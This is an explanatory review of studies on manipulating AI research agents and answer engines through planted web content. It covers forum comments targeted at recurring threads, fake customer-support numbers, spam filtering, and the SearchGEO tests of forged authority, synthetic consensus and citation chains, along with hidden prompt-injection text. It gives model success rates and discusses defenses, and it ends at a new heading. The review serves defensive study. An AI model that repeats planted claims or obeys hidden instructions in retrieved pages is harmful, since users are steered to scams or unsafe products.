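A popular forum thread can turn up repeatedly in a deep-research agent's searches, because they are all about the same subject. This may make the agent easier to manipulate than one would expect, given that outsiders can't predict the wording of its many searches and one page among dozens should carry little weight.

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included canceling Amazon Prime, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and cryptocurrencies. A user-written page counted as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. STORM had 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common,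 so a single comment on one of those pages could affect both agents.

For a given agent, the paper defines the recurrence of a page u over a set of questions Q as

ρ(u; Q) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Recurrence is the share of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves page u. R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, and the bracketed term is 1 if u is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The sum runs over every question in Q, and |Q| is the number of questions.

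Suppose an agent answers four questions about canceling an internet service and retrieves 25 pages for each. One Reddit thread appears in the results for three of the four questions, so its recurrence is 0.75. The thread accounts for only 3 of the 100 results, but whoever adds a comment to it can reach three of the four reports.

More searching can increase the risk of retrieving an altered page. If each search has an independent 10% chance of returning a given thread, an agent that runs ten searches has a 65% chance of retrieving it at least once. STORM retrieved 28.4 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 5.9 for OmniThink. It also encountered the altered page most often, though three agents are too few to establish a trend.

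The choice of questions probably makes recurrence look stronger than it would be among real users. The researchers started from 16 questions and had a language model reword each one ten times, so most questions on a topic mean nearly the same thing. All three agents searched through Google, while ChatGPT retrieves mostly different pages and presumably has its own recurring threads. Recurrence also varied by topic. With STORM, 48 user-written pages recurred for canceling Xfinity, Comcast's internet service, but only one for weight-loss supplements.

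### An altered web that only the agents saw

The attacker finds a user-written page that searches on a topic often return and adds a short recommendation to it. The text fits the whole topic, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the question. In one test, a 12-word sentence on an Austin food forum praised Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that doesn't exist. Without the sentence, Co-STORM's report suggested Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo. With it, the report also called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

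Publishing such text would have misled the public, so the researchers built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between the agent and its search tool. The agent searches the real web. If the results include the chosen page, the program adds the sentence to the text the agent receives. Otherwise it changes nothing, so the agent sees the page only if its own search returns it.

This emulation leaves out several obstacles that an attacker could face. No moderator could delete the comment, and no search engine had to index it. When the agents read only snippets, the program always included the sentence, but a real search engine shows only a few lines of a long thread and may well leave that sentence out. The researchers also chose their pages from the agents' search records and used 80% of each topic's questions when writing the text, so they knew more than most attackers would. However, they put the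 text at the end of the page, which is the least favorable place for it.

### How often the agents named the invented product

Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make, so by default the agents read snippets of about 25 words instead of full threads. The researchers added about 13 words to one page's snippet. In a second setting, they took full threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words to up to three threads per topic.

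| Setting and agent | Altered text reached the agent | Reports naming the invented entity, when it did | Reports naming it, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Snippets, STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Snippets, OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Full threads, Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Full threads, STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Full threads, OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

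The study's best-known figures, 38% to 51% for snippets and 30% to 53% for full threads, cover only the runs in which the agent received the altered text. The abstract calls them citation rates, but they are the share of reports that named the invented entity. Over all runs, the rates were 22% to 37% for snippets and 18% to 31% for full threads. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, seems to be referring to these overall rates when he puts success at 20% to 40% in Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*. He adds that each run costs an attacker about two cents.

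Citation rates differed again. Co-STORM cited the altered page in every report for which it received the text, but named the invented entity in only about half of them.

Reading full threads instead of snippets made the agents somewhat less vulnerable when up to three pages were altered in both settings. With snippets, the agents named the entity in 62%, 52% and 42% of the runs where the text arrived. With full threads, the rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower, even though the added text was ten times as long. The table shows a smaller gap because its snippet runs had only one altered page, while its full-thread runs had up to three.

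In the full threads, the added text made up only 0.5% to 4% of what the agents retrieved. Such a small share can still affect a report on the best restaurants in Austin, because the report is a list and the agents can add a new name without support from most of their sources. As in a data void, no other page contradicts the claim.

The results by topic mostly fit this explanation. When the altered snippet reached the systems, Co-STORM named the invented brunch place in 89% of reports and STORM in 70%. The rates fell to 14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM on the choice between a Roomba and a Dyson, which leaves little room for a third product. Cryptocurrency is an exception, since a list of coins has room for any number of entries. STORM never named the invented BananaCoin, and Co-STORM named it in only 30% of reports, perhaps because models recommend investments more cautiously. All these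 rates come from small numbers of reports.

Checking the citations would not always expose the problem. One OmniThink report opened with praise for Sol Azteca and attributed it to the websites of two real competitors, Suerte and Matt's El Rancho.

### Questions about supplements

For the revised paper, the researchers added a test with 460 questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take something, often a peptide or longevity drug with little formal evidence behind it. In the published example, the added sentence was written as if by a user who had found one compound disappointing and switched to another, which the researchers had made up.

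The altered text reached the agent for 99 questions (22%), and 46 reports (10%) named the invented compound. When the text reached the agent, it repeated the name 46% of the time, about as often as in the main test, so the overall rate was lower because the agent retrieved the text less often. The 10% rate is still high for a compound that people might inject, and it is probably a better guide to the reach of one altered page than results for 11 versions of the same question, because these questions came from people with different concerns.

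The example also shows how a report can make a planted anonymous anecdote look like part of a survey. Co-STORM cited real figures from 42 reviews on Drugs.com, including that 19% of users had found the original compound less effective. It added in the same sentence that some of them had switched to the invented compound for better results.

### What the study could not test on commercial agents

OpenAI and Google run their agents' searches on their own servers, so the researchers could not intercept those searches with a program. They could only ask OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the same 176 questions and examine the citations. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 12.1% led to user-generated pages, and 102 of those pages were cited for more than one question on the same topic. Gemini cited one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity for 19 questions. Only 3 of the OpenAI agent's 748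 citations led to user-generated pages, and none of those pages recurred.

Gemini therefore relies on pages that an attacker could alter, but the study doesn't show whether it would repeat what the attacker added. OpenAI's agent may be much safer, or it may read forum pages without citing them and still repeat their recommendations. The three open-source agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might be less likely to repeat planted text.

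Later experiments suggest that newer models are still vulnerable. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source agents running on three 2026 models, as well as Gemini Deep Research. Each agent was given one false but credible-looking document per task. On average, 54.7% of the final reports adopted the false conclusion, and none did without the document. By default, the documents looked like research papers from respected institutions, so they were probably more persuasive than a forum comment. The researchers also placed them where the agents would find them, so the 54.7% doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a page retrieved.

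More searching may help an agent after it encounters a planted page. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models recommended fake brands less often when they could search in several rounds than when they received all the pages at once, but the models did not consistently get better at recognizing the planted evidence.

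### Removing user-written pages

The most direct defense is to drop Reddit and similar sites from the search results. Zhang and colleagues removed eight such platforms, including YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's results and reran the 176 questions without any planted text. The agent retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and made 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

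The researchers did not run the attack with the block in place. Testing it on those eight platforms was hardly necessary, because the altered text could no longer reach the agent. But an attacker could add the same sentence to a forum that isn't on the list, such as Xfinity's own customer forum, which several of the study's sample reports cite.

The abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, which is a strong way to describe a drop of 0.04 points. The researchers argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. They may well be right, since a company has little reason to explain on its official page how customers got past its retention department. But they did not measure that loss. How much blocking harms the reports will remain unknown until someone tests it, for example by asking people who know Austin's restaurants,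 or who have tried to cancel Xfinity, to compare reports with and without forum pages. OpenAI's agent does at least show that a commercial product can work while citing almost no forum pages.

An engine's use of forum posts could also depend on the topic. Forum posts are often the best source on whether a brunch place is worth the wait, but a poor source on whether a peptide is safe.

### Screening the pages and the reports

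Another defense is to keep the forum pages but look for planted text in them. A common method measures perplexity, which is how unpredictable a piece of writing is to a language model. It works against older attacks that used garbled strings of words to fool a retrieval system. The researchers tested three perplexity detectors on 300 altered snippets and 300 untouched ones of similar length. The detectors scored only 0.615 to 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The altered snippets read more smoothly than what Reddit users normally write, so a filter for odd wording would have removed more genuine comments than planted ones.

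A language model could instead read each page and judge whether someone had manipulated it. The researchers estimated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They did not test how well the checks would work. The smaller increase seems manageable for a product that already makes dozens of calls per report. Accuracy is the harder problem, since an honest tip about a little-known restaurant can read exactly like a planted one.

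Zhu and colleagues offer some support for a separate check. Before their main experiment, they asked five models with web search about each document directly and kept only the documents that all five judged misleading. Three of those models then ran the agents that adopted the false conclusions. Because the documents were selected this way, the results don't give a detection rate, but a model can evidently miss in a long task what it would catch in a short one. Telling the agents to verify evidence and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim both reduced the adoption of false conclusions but didn't eliminate it.

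Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the attack from the finished report. They compared each report that named an invented entity with the clean report on the same question. The average similarity in meaning was between 0.86 and 0.89, where 1 is identical. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80, so the altered reports did not stand out. The clean pairs answered different questions, however, and two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Still, comparing whole reports was never likely to reveal the attack, because one added sentence changes a long report very little.

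Checking each recommendation separately looks more promising, although the study didn't test it. Before naming a product or business, an agent could search for it. If only one comment mentions it, the agent could leave it out or say where the recommendation came from. This would probably have caught the invented names in these experiments. A real scam would be harder to catch because it usually has a website and perhaps some reviews. The check could also count against an honest new business that has neither.

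### What forum moderators did

Companies were already trying to influence AI answers through Reddit. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting separate new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* puts the forum's membership at roughly 830,000. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blame companies that sell these products and want chatbots to pick up their posts. The revised Cornell Tech paper says the change followed publicity about its findings, but the moderators announced the change more than two weeks before 404 Media covered the study. They were probably reacting to what they had seen on their own forum.

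Members can still discuss the banned topics in weekly threads, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). One moderator described a tactic close to the one in the study. Someone posts a broad question that attracts many replies, and brands then mention themselves in the thread. The accounts often have an ordinary posting history. Moderators mostly learn to recognize the pattern, and they worry about punishing innocent members.

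404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a Reddit post that moderators eventually deleted. An apparently ordinary member asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. After others replied, the member added a link to the app, claiming that people kept asking for it. A moderator believed that the app's creators had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. None of this shows how often such posts changed an AI answer.

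Weekly threads give volunteers fewer places to check and make it harder for companies to start the popular discussions that agents later retrieve. But the old threads remain, and some may be the pages that agents keep retrieving. Closing those threads to new comments would address the Cornell Tech attack more directly. It would also stop an honest member from warning, where the next reader or agent is most likely to look, that a recommended compound had made them ill.

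Zhang told 404 Media that a comment's wording often doesn't show whether it is planted, and that a forum can hardly ban restaurant recommendations. Reddit says it has systems for detecting coordinated manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them. That check would not stop human posters, and PPC Land reports that some brands pay people to post.

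## Scam pages and fake customer support numbers

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published a study of a fraud campaign known as Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) explains how it works. Fraudsters fill the web with posts that list their own phone number as a well-known company's support line. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Google how to cancel a flight may get that number. The person who answers sounds professional, offers to help, and charges far more than the airline would.

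An airline sets and publishes its own phone number, so an answer engine could check a number against the published one before giving it out. No equivalent source exists for checking whether a little-known restaurant deserves a forum's recommendation.

### Confirmed answers and inferred scale

The researchers' system detected active attacks in which fraudsters impersonated 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. AI answer engines may have given out false phone numbers for far fewer of them. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il says only that AI answers "in some cases" present the fraudsters' contacts as real. Neither outlet reports how many questions the researchers asked, how many answers were wrong, or how much money anyone lost.

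Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting program. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the results reliably. That is a fair reason to doubt a single screenshot, but a fake support number that appears in one answer out of fifty can still reach many people. Asking the same questions many times and publishing how often fake numbers appear would resolve the question better than either side has.

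The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin was scammed while trying to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. He called a number that he said Google's AI Overviews had highlighted as Royal Caribbean's. The person who answered knew the real shuttle prices and pickup points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two fraudulent charges appeared on his card the next day, and he canceled the card and had them reversed. The Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for Disney and Princess cruises.

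Aurascape, a company that sells AI security products, described a similar campaign in December 2025. An AI assistant gave a scam number as the official Emirates reservations line, then gave the same number for British Airways. AI Overviews also returned several false numbers for Emirates. Even some correct answers drew on pages that contained scam numbers, so a test of the final answers alone would have understated how often the systems used planted pages.

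Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) measures how often AI answers contain malicious links, though it covers login pages rather than phone numbers. In June, the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to access accounts at large banks and retailers. About 50 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. In one, Copilot's first link was a copy of Wells Fargo's login page. Netcraft, which sells protection against such sites, infers that scammers are designing pages for AI engines. Some probably are, but a phishing page can appear in an answer even if it wasn't designed for AI.

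### What happened to older search spam

The best evidence suggests that AI answer engines keep out most traditional search spam, even though they can repeat a planted phone number. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study from Fudan University, found that engines kept out 99.78% of spam pages that had succeeded on Google.

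The researchers ran 11,800 search terms through Google. Some were trending topics and others related to illegal goods or services. Among the top 50 results for each term, they looked for five kinds of spam:

- keyword stuffing, which crams popular search terms into a page
- link farms, networks of poor sites that link to one another to look important
- redirection, often from a reputable site with a security flaw to the spammer's own
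- cloaking, which gives search engines a decoy page
- semantic confusion, which hides an illicit advertisement inside copied legitimate text

They chose 200 examples of each, then entered the same search terms three times in ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source engines.

On average, the engines didn't search in 15.7% of cases. When they did search, 98.2% of the spam pages didn't appear in the results. Of those that did, 85.2% weren't among the sources of the final answer. So out of 1,000 spam pages, the engines would run a search for about 843, retrieve 15, and use 2 as sources.

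The averages hide some weaknesses. Komo's rates imply that about 4.5% of the semantic confusion pages reached its answers. ChatGPT let nothing through, but it didn't search for 75.8% of the terms, mostly because it mistook a bare search term for a statement. Skipping those searches wouldn't protect someone who asks for an airline's phone number, since that question plainly calls for a search. The products also ran on older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

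The 98.2% figure probably overstates how much spam the engines recognized. Chen and colleagues counted a page as blocked whenever it didn't appear, and they had no legitimate pages for comparison. All the spam came from Google's top 50 results, and Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT mostly retrieves other pages, so many legitimate pages would presumably have counted as "blocked" too.

Rewriting the user's query had a similar effect. When the researchers put the engines' rewritten queries into Google, about 98% no longer brought up the spam page. Even very small changes in wording left fewer than 10% of the spam pages in the results. Rewriting protects users from spam that depends on exact wording, but again nobody checked how many honest pages disappeared.

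### Pages written for language models

In a second experiment, the researchers built 450 websites promoting invented brands, in nine groups of 50. One group had ordinary pages and another used semantic confusion. Each of the other seven used a different technique meant to make AI engines more likely to pick the site, such as shorter paragraphs or text written to match the engine's likely rewrites of a query. The researchers asked each engine ten times for product recommendations and recorded which sites appeared.

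The paper reports each group's percentage of all appearances. For three of the groups, the table gives the smallest whole numbers that fit those percentages at the final answer stage.

| Engine | Appearances, all nine groups | Ordinary pages | Anticipated queries | Shorter paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Komo | 41 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Khoj | 85 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| STORM | 221 | 31 | 36 | 18 |
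| Perplexica | 31 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT Researcher | 37 | 0 | 9 | 22 |

According to the abstract, the two techniques doubled the manipulation rate. If these counts are right, pages with shorter paragraphs appeared about 1.9 times as often as ordinary pages overall, and pages with anticipated queries about 1.4 times as often. The results varied a lot between engines. In STORM, pages with shorter paragraphs did worse than ordinary pages. Perplexity's figures may come from only eight appearances. Open WebUI retrieved some of the sites but used none in its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open them.

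*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that engines filter out old spam at retrieval while tactics aimed at language models still get through. Netcraft draws much the same conclusion. But the study tested the two differently. The old spam had to compete with the whole web, whereas in the second experiment the engines were told to search only within a domain the researchers controlled. This was a sensible way to avoid polluting real search results, but it removed the hardest step. The second experiment therefore shows which style an engine favors among similar planted pages, but not how often any of them would beat honest pages in an open search.

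### Why spam filters miss a fake support page

The fraud cases show that an engine can benefit from a search index's spam filters and still give out a scammer's number. Old spam tends to have flaws that a machine can detect, such as a strange pattern of links or text that has little to do with the search. But a post that gives a fake phone number for Lufthansa is relevant, readable and about the right length, and the number may be the only thing wrong with it.

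Favoring reputable sites doesn't solve this, because fraudsters use those sites too. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of links to highly ranked domains was nearly 50% larger than Google's, and warned that this could make compromised reputable sites more dangerous. Aurascape found scam numbers in files on hacked government and university sites, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Removing the posts may not be enough either, because archived copies can keep supplying the false numbers, according to Globes. OpenAI told the Post that ChatGPT's information can take time to update after a page comes down.

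The 99.78% is the chance of keeping out one particular spam page, but a fraudster can publish many pages and needs only one to get through. Globes reports thousands of new malicious posts a day. If a fraudster published 100 pages and each had an independent 0.22% chance of reaching an answer, at least one would appear in about 20% of answers. Real pages aren't independent, and fake support posts may do better or worse than old spam, but a very low success rate per page can still mean a serious risk per question.

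Unusually worded searches may also help scammers. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports that Rivlin searched for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa". Google told the Post that AI Overviews directs people to official information for common searches and that it was working on "rarer queries like these". An airline's contact page is unlikely to match every phrase a customer might type, and scammers can write posts for the phrases it misses.

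### Why counting mentions fails

If errors are random noise, agreement between pages should be excellent evidence that a phone number is correct. When two websites each get one random digit of a ten-digit number wrong, the chance that they list the same wrong number is only about 1%, because there are 90 possibilities. Two sites could still copy the same outdated number. A fraudster, however, can make a thousand pages agree by posting the same false number on each.

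A citation does little to show that a phone number is correct. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI products 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. When an engine cited a page, the number it gave was on that page 93% of the time, but 59% of the sources the engines copied from belonged to third parties. Only 64% of the numbers appeared on the company's own customer service pages.

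The other 36% were not all scams. Some may have been real numbers for another department or country, as Seer Interactive acknowledges in the case of the hotel group IHG. The agency also sells services to companies worried about their AI answers. Its scores for individual engines run from 68% to 89%, which can't average 64%, so they must measure something else. Still, the difference between 93% and 64% shows why finding the number on the cited page shouldn't reassure a reader too much.

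### Checking the number with the company

An engine could require the number to appear on the company's own website or in a verified business record, rather than counting mentions. It would look up the company's domain in a trusted record, then compare the number with the one on that site's contact page. If they didn't match, it would link to the contact page and give no number. The user would need one more click, which seems reasonable when the alternative might be a fraudulent call center.

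An engine that checks a support number against the company's official domain has to get that domain from somewhere other than the search that produced the number. Netcraft found an AI search tool recommending a fake shop when asked for the official Kohl's website, so an engine that relied on its own answer about which site was official could approve the scam. The engine also has to match the whole domain, since a phishing address may differ from the real one by only a letter or two.

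Some official domains carry text that the company didn't write. An engine that accepted anything on Xfinity's website would accept a stranger's post on the customer forum. Spammers can also use a site's internal search to make their advertisements appear under its address. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Dark*, found more than 10,000 popular websites that spammers had abused this way. An engine should therefore accept the company's contact page or app rather than every page on the domain.

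Verified records may lack legitimate customer service numbers. Blumenthal and Lily Ray, the search consultant, told the Post that Google should take business numbers only from its databases of vetted information. But in Seer Interactive's test, only 27% of the numbers matched the company's Google Business Profile, perhaps because many profiles list a corporate office instead of customer service. If the percentages cover the same answers, at least 37% of the numbers were on the company's own service pages but not in its profile, and a strict rule based on those profiles would have rejected them. The records need to include what each number is for and which country it serves.

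Chen and colleagues note that Perplexity and OpenAI let whoever sets up a search restrict it to chosen domains. This doesn't automatically check every phone number, and how well it works depends on which domains are chosen. In the researchers' own experiment, engines restricted to a domain full of planted websites recommended products from it. Google has the business records, but Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) reported in March that AI Overviews was still picking up numbers without verifying them. Ray's simpler proposal is for Google to stop showing AI Overviews on searches for business phone numbers.

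An engine could also search for the number before giving it out. Rivlin's number turned up for three cruise lines and Aurascape's for two competing airlines, which should have raised suspicion. Companies with the same owner may share a call center, so a shared number would be a reason to look further but not proof of fraud. Fraudsters could evade this check with a separate number for each brand, but that would cost them more and leave fewer posts supporting each number.

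Some companies have no support phone number. Android Central describes a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery delivery service, who called a supposed support line. The person who answered asked the customer to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so any support number listed for it was false, even if many pages gave the same one. An answer engine that checked the company's support page could have told the customer to use the chat.

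## How thirteen models judged planted evidence

A model that receives a planted page may still leave the page's claim out of its answer. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately by giving 13 language models search results in which planted pages had already replaced some of the real ones. The share of answers that recommended the attacker's product or service ranged from zero for one model to 31.4% for another.

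Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Most invite a recommendation, such as a supplement for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers invented something for an attacker to promote. For the diabetes question, they invented GlucoBalance Pro, a supplement supposedly proven to control blood sugar. Each model answered every question once with untouched Google results and six times with different kinds of planted content. That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. No answer based on untouched results recommended an invented brand.

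The first search always returned the planted content, either as the top result or as the top three in a list of up to ten. The model could search again, and a sufficiently different query returned only real pages. The success rates therefore don't account for the difficulty of getting a page retrieved, and in the data void experiment no low-visibility page was retrieved.

An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the brand as legitimate, even if it also advised seeing a doctor first. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers, but it had also drafted the planted pages and was one of the 13 models under test, which could have biased the scores. As a check, Claude Opus 4.7 scored a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers and agreed with the original scores every time. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote a sample of the planted pages, and GPT-5.4-mini resisted these about as well as the originals. These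 checks covered only part of the data but would probably have exposed a large bias.

### Hidden instructions and false evidence

The crudest attack hid text in a page that looked harmless in a browser, for example by putting it in a code comment. Hidden instructions telling AI systems to present the brand as an established option worked in 0.3% of cases, while hidden made-up findings, such as one attributed to a study of 8,400 people, worked in 2.4%. Putting the claim in the snippet of an otherwise neutral page worked in 1.2%.

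Visible imitations of good evidence worked much more often. A single page with forged authority, such as a review in an invented medical journal, worked in 14.2% of cases. Synthetic consensus, in which an institution's brief, a news article and a forum thread all praised the brand, worked in 24.8%. The most effective attack added a chain of citations, in which a review cited an authoritative-looking page and a forum post cited both. This attack worked in 37.2% of cases.

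Developers train models to ignore commands in retrieved pages, but a false study contains no command. The model reads the pages and recommends something, as the user asked, and goes wrong because the pages are false. So a model can be nearly immune to prompt injection and still recommend GlucoBalance Pro. The difference was clearest for Gemini 3 Flash, where the instruction worked for 1 of the 44 questions and the made-up finding, hidden in the same places, worked for 8. The 0.3% doesn't mean that prompt injection is solved, since the instructions were blunt and nobody adapted them to a particular model.

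An earlier test, *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It added one unreliable page to five real search results in 300 cases and tried them on 17 models. Misinformation was the most serious of the five risks, while prompt injection was less effective than average. When GPT-5 could run its own searches, no injection succeeded against it, but it remained vulnerable to the other attacks. The true difference between misinformation and injection may be larger, because the test kept only cases that had already worked on a small model. About 19% of the draft misinformation cases passed this screening, compared with 7% of the injection cases.

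Signs of authority may influence models more now than they did a few years ago. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on pairs of real web passages that disagreed, for instance about whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding scientific references to a passage had no effect or even made it less convincing, while adding a sentence that said the passage was about the question made it substantially more convincing. But the models saw only the text, without the web address, so the study couldn't test the effect of a respectable-looking publisher. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) named a source for each conflicting fact. Most of its 13 models, all free to download, favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. That preference is generally sensible,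 but attackers can exploit it by forging signs of authority.

Counting only outright recommendations misses some of the damage, because 15.0% of the failed citation-chain attacks still moved the answer noticeably toward the attacker's claim. The figure for hidden-text attacks was under 3%, which gives a rough idea of how much answers vary on their own.

### Differences between models

The table gives the attack success rate for each model. "All attacks" also includes the hidden text and the misleading snippets, which rarely worked.

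| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
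| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but many of the smaller gaps could be. Each model faced each attack only 44 times, so one answer changes a score by 2.3 percentage points. The researchers emphasize that Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to consensus than to citation chains, but the difference is three answers, 32 against 29. Claude's score of zero is also somewhat uncertain, because the 264 attacks reuse the same 44 questions and other questions might have produced a few failures.

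The best models seem to have resisted the planted evidence in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question and apparently relied more on its training. Frequent searching did not guarantee resistance, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per question and still recommended the planted brand in 9.1% of cases.

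Results also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, citation chains worked in 66% of the technology cases but only 18% of the finance cases. The lower finance figure is consistent with the Cornell Tech agents' caution about an invented cryptocurrency.

A different attack can change the ranking. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, asked models to rank seven listings, one of which truthfully stated that it did not contain "blizyester", a substance the researchers had invented. They then supplied a search result linking the invented substance to serious harm. On most of the subjects tested, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the "blizyester-free" item up, because the other six listings offered no such assurance. GPT-5.4 and Grok models mostly did not. Here the attacker benefits from the model's caution, and the Claude family no longer comes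 out on top. (The Claude models in this test were Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8, so Sonnet 4.6 might have done better.)

Newer versions have since replaced several models in the table. Davidson and colleagues date the release of Claude Sonnet 5 to June 30, 2026, the same month as the SearchGEO study. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested MiniMax-M3, the successor to MiniMax-M2.7, in August, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 in April. The table includes both Gemini 3 Flash and its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The successor did a little better overall but worse against citation chains, so an upgrade doesn't reliably fix the problem. I would use the table to see how much models can differ rather than to choose one today.

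### Three sources, or one source three times

Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages using only Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus worked in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing the same authoritative page two or three times worked about as often as showing it once. Moving the planted pages down the list made no clear difference, but the test had about 44 answers per position and could have missed a moderate effect.

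Gemini ignored copies of a page but gave full credit to three differently written pages from the same attacker. This would be good judgment if errors were independent, because a second witness adds a lot of evidence and a copy adds none. In the earlier example of a majority vote among five sources, the attacker needed three of them to be sure of winning. Here three pages out of ten were usually enough, because the other seven didn't mention GlucoBalance Pro and so didn't contradict the attacker's claims.

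The models' failure with citation chains is more embarrassing, because they could have detected the problem from the pages alone, without knowing who published them. The review and the forum post both lead back to the same first page, so a reader who follows the citations finds only one piece of evidence.

The finding about repetition comes from one model, Gemini, and the repeated page was of a different type from the consensus pages. Repeating one of the consensus pages would have been a fairer comparison. Other models do respond to plain repetition. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models one fact from a government agency and a conflicting one from a social media user. When the user's version appeared twice, all 13 preferred it. The average shift was 30 percentage points, nearly as large as the 34 points when a second user supplied the same text. When both users were named above a single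 copy, the shift was only 6 points. The shift therefore depended mostly on how often the text appeared, and hardly at all on how many people were named as its source. The models were mostly small and had to pick an answer without any reasoning, which may explain why Gemini behaved differently.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models give too much credit to several papers from the same clinical trial, even when they recognize the shared trial. Newsrooms handle such cases with the two-source rule, which, as *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes, counts independent sources and not publications. But software can't easily apply this rule by comparing texts. In the same study, standard similarity measures rated independent reports of an event nearly as close to the original story as rewrites of it, so an engine that merged similar pages could discard real confirmation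 along with the copies.

### When true pages contradict the false one

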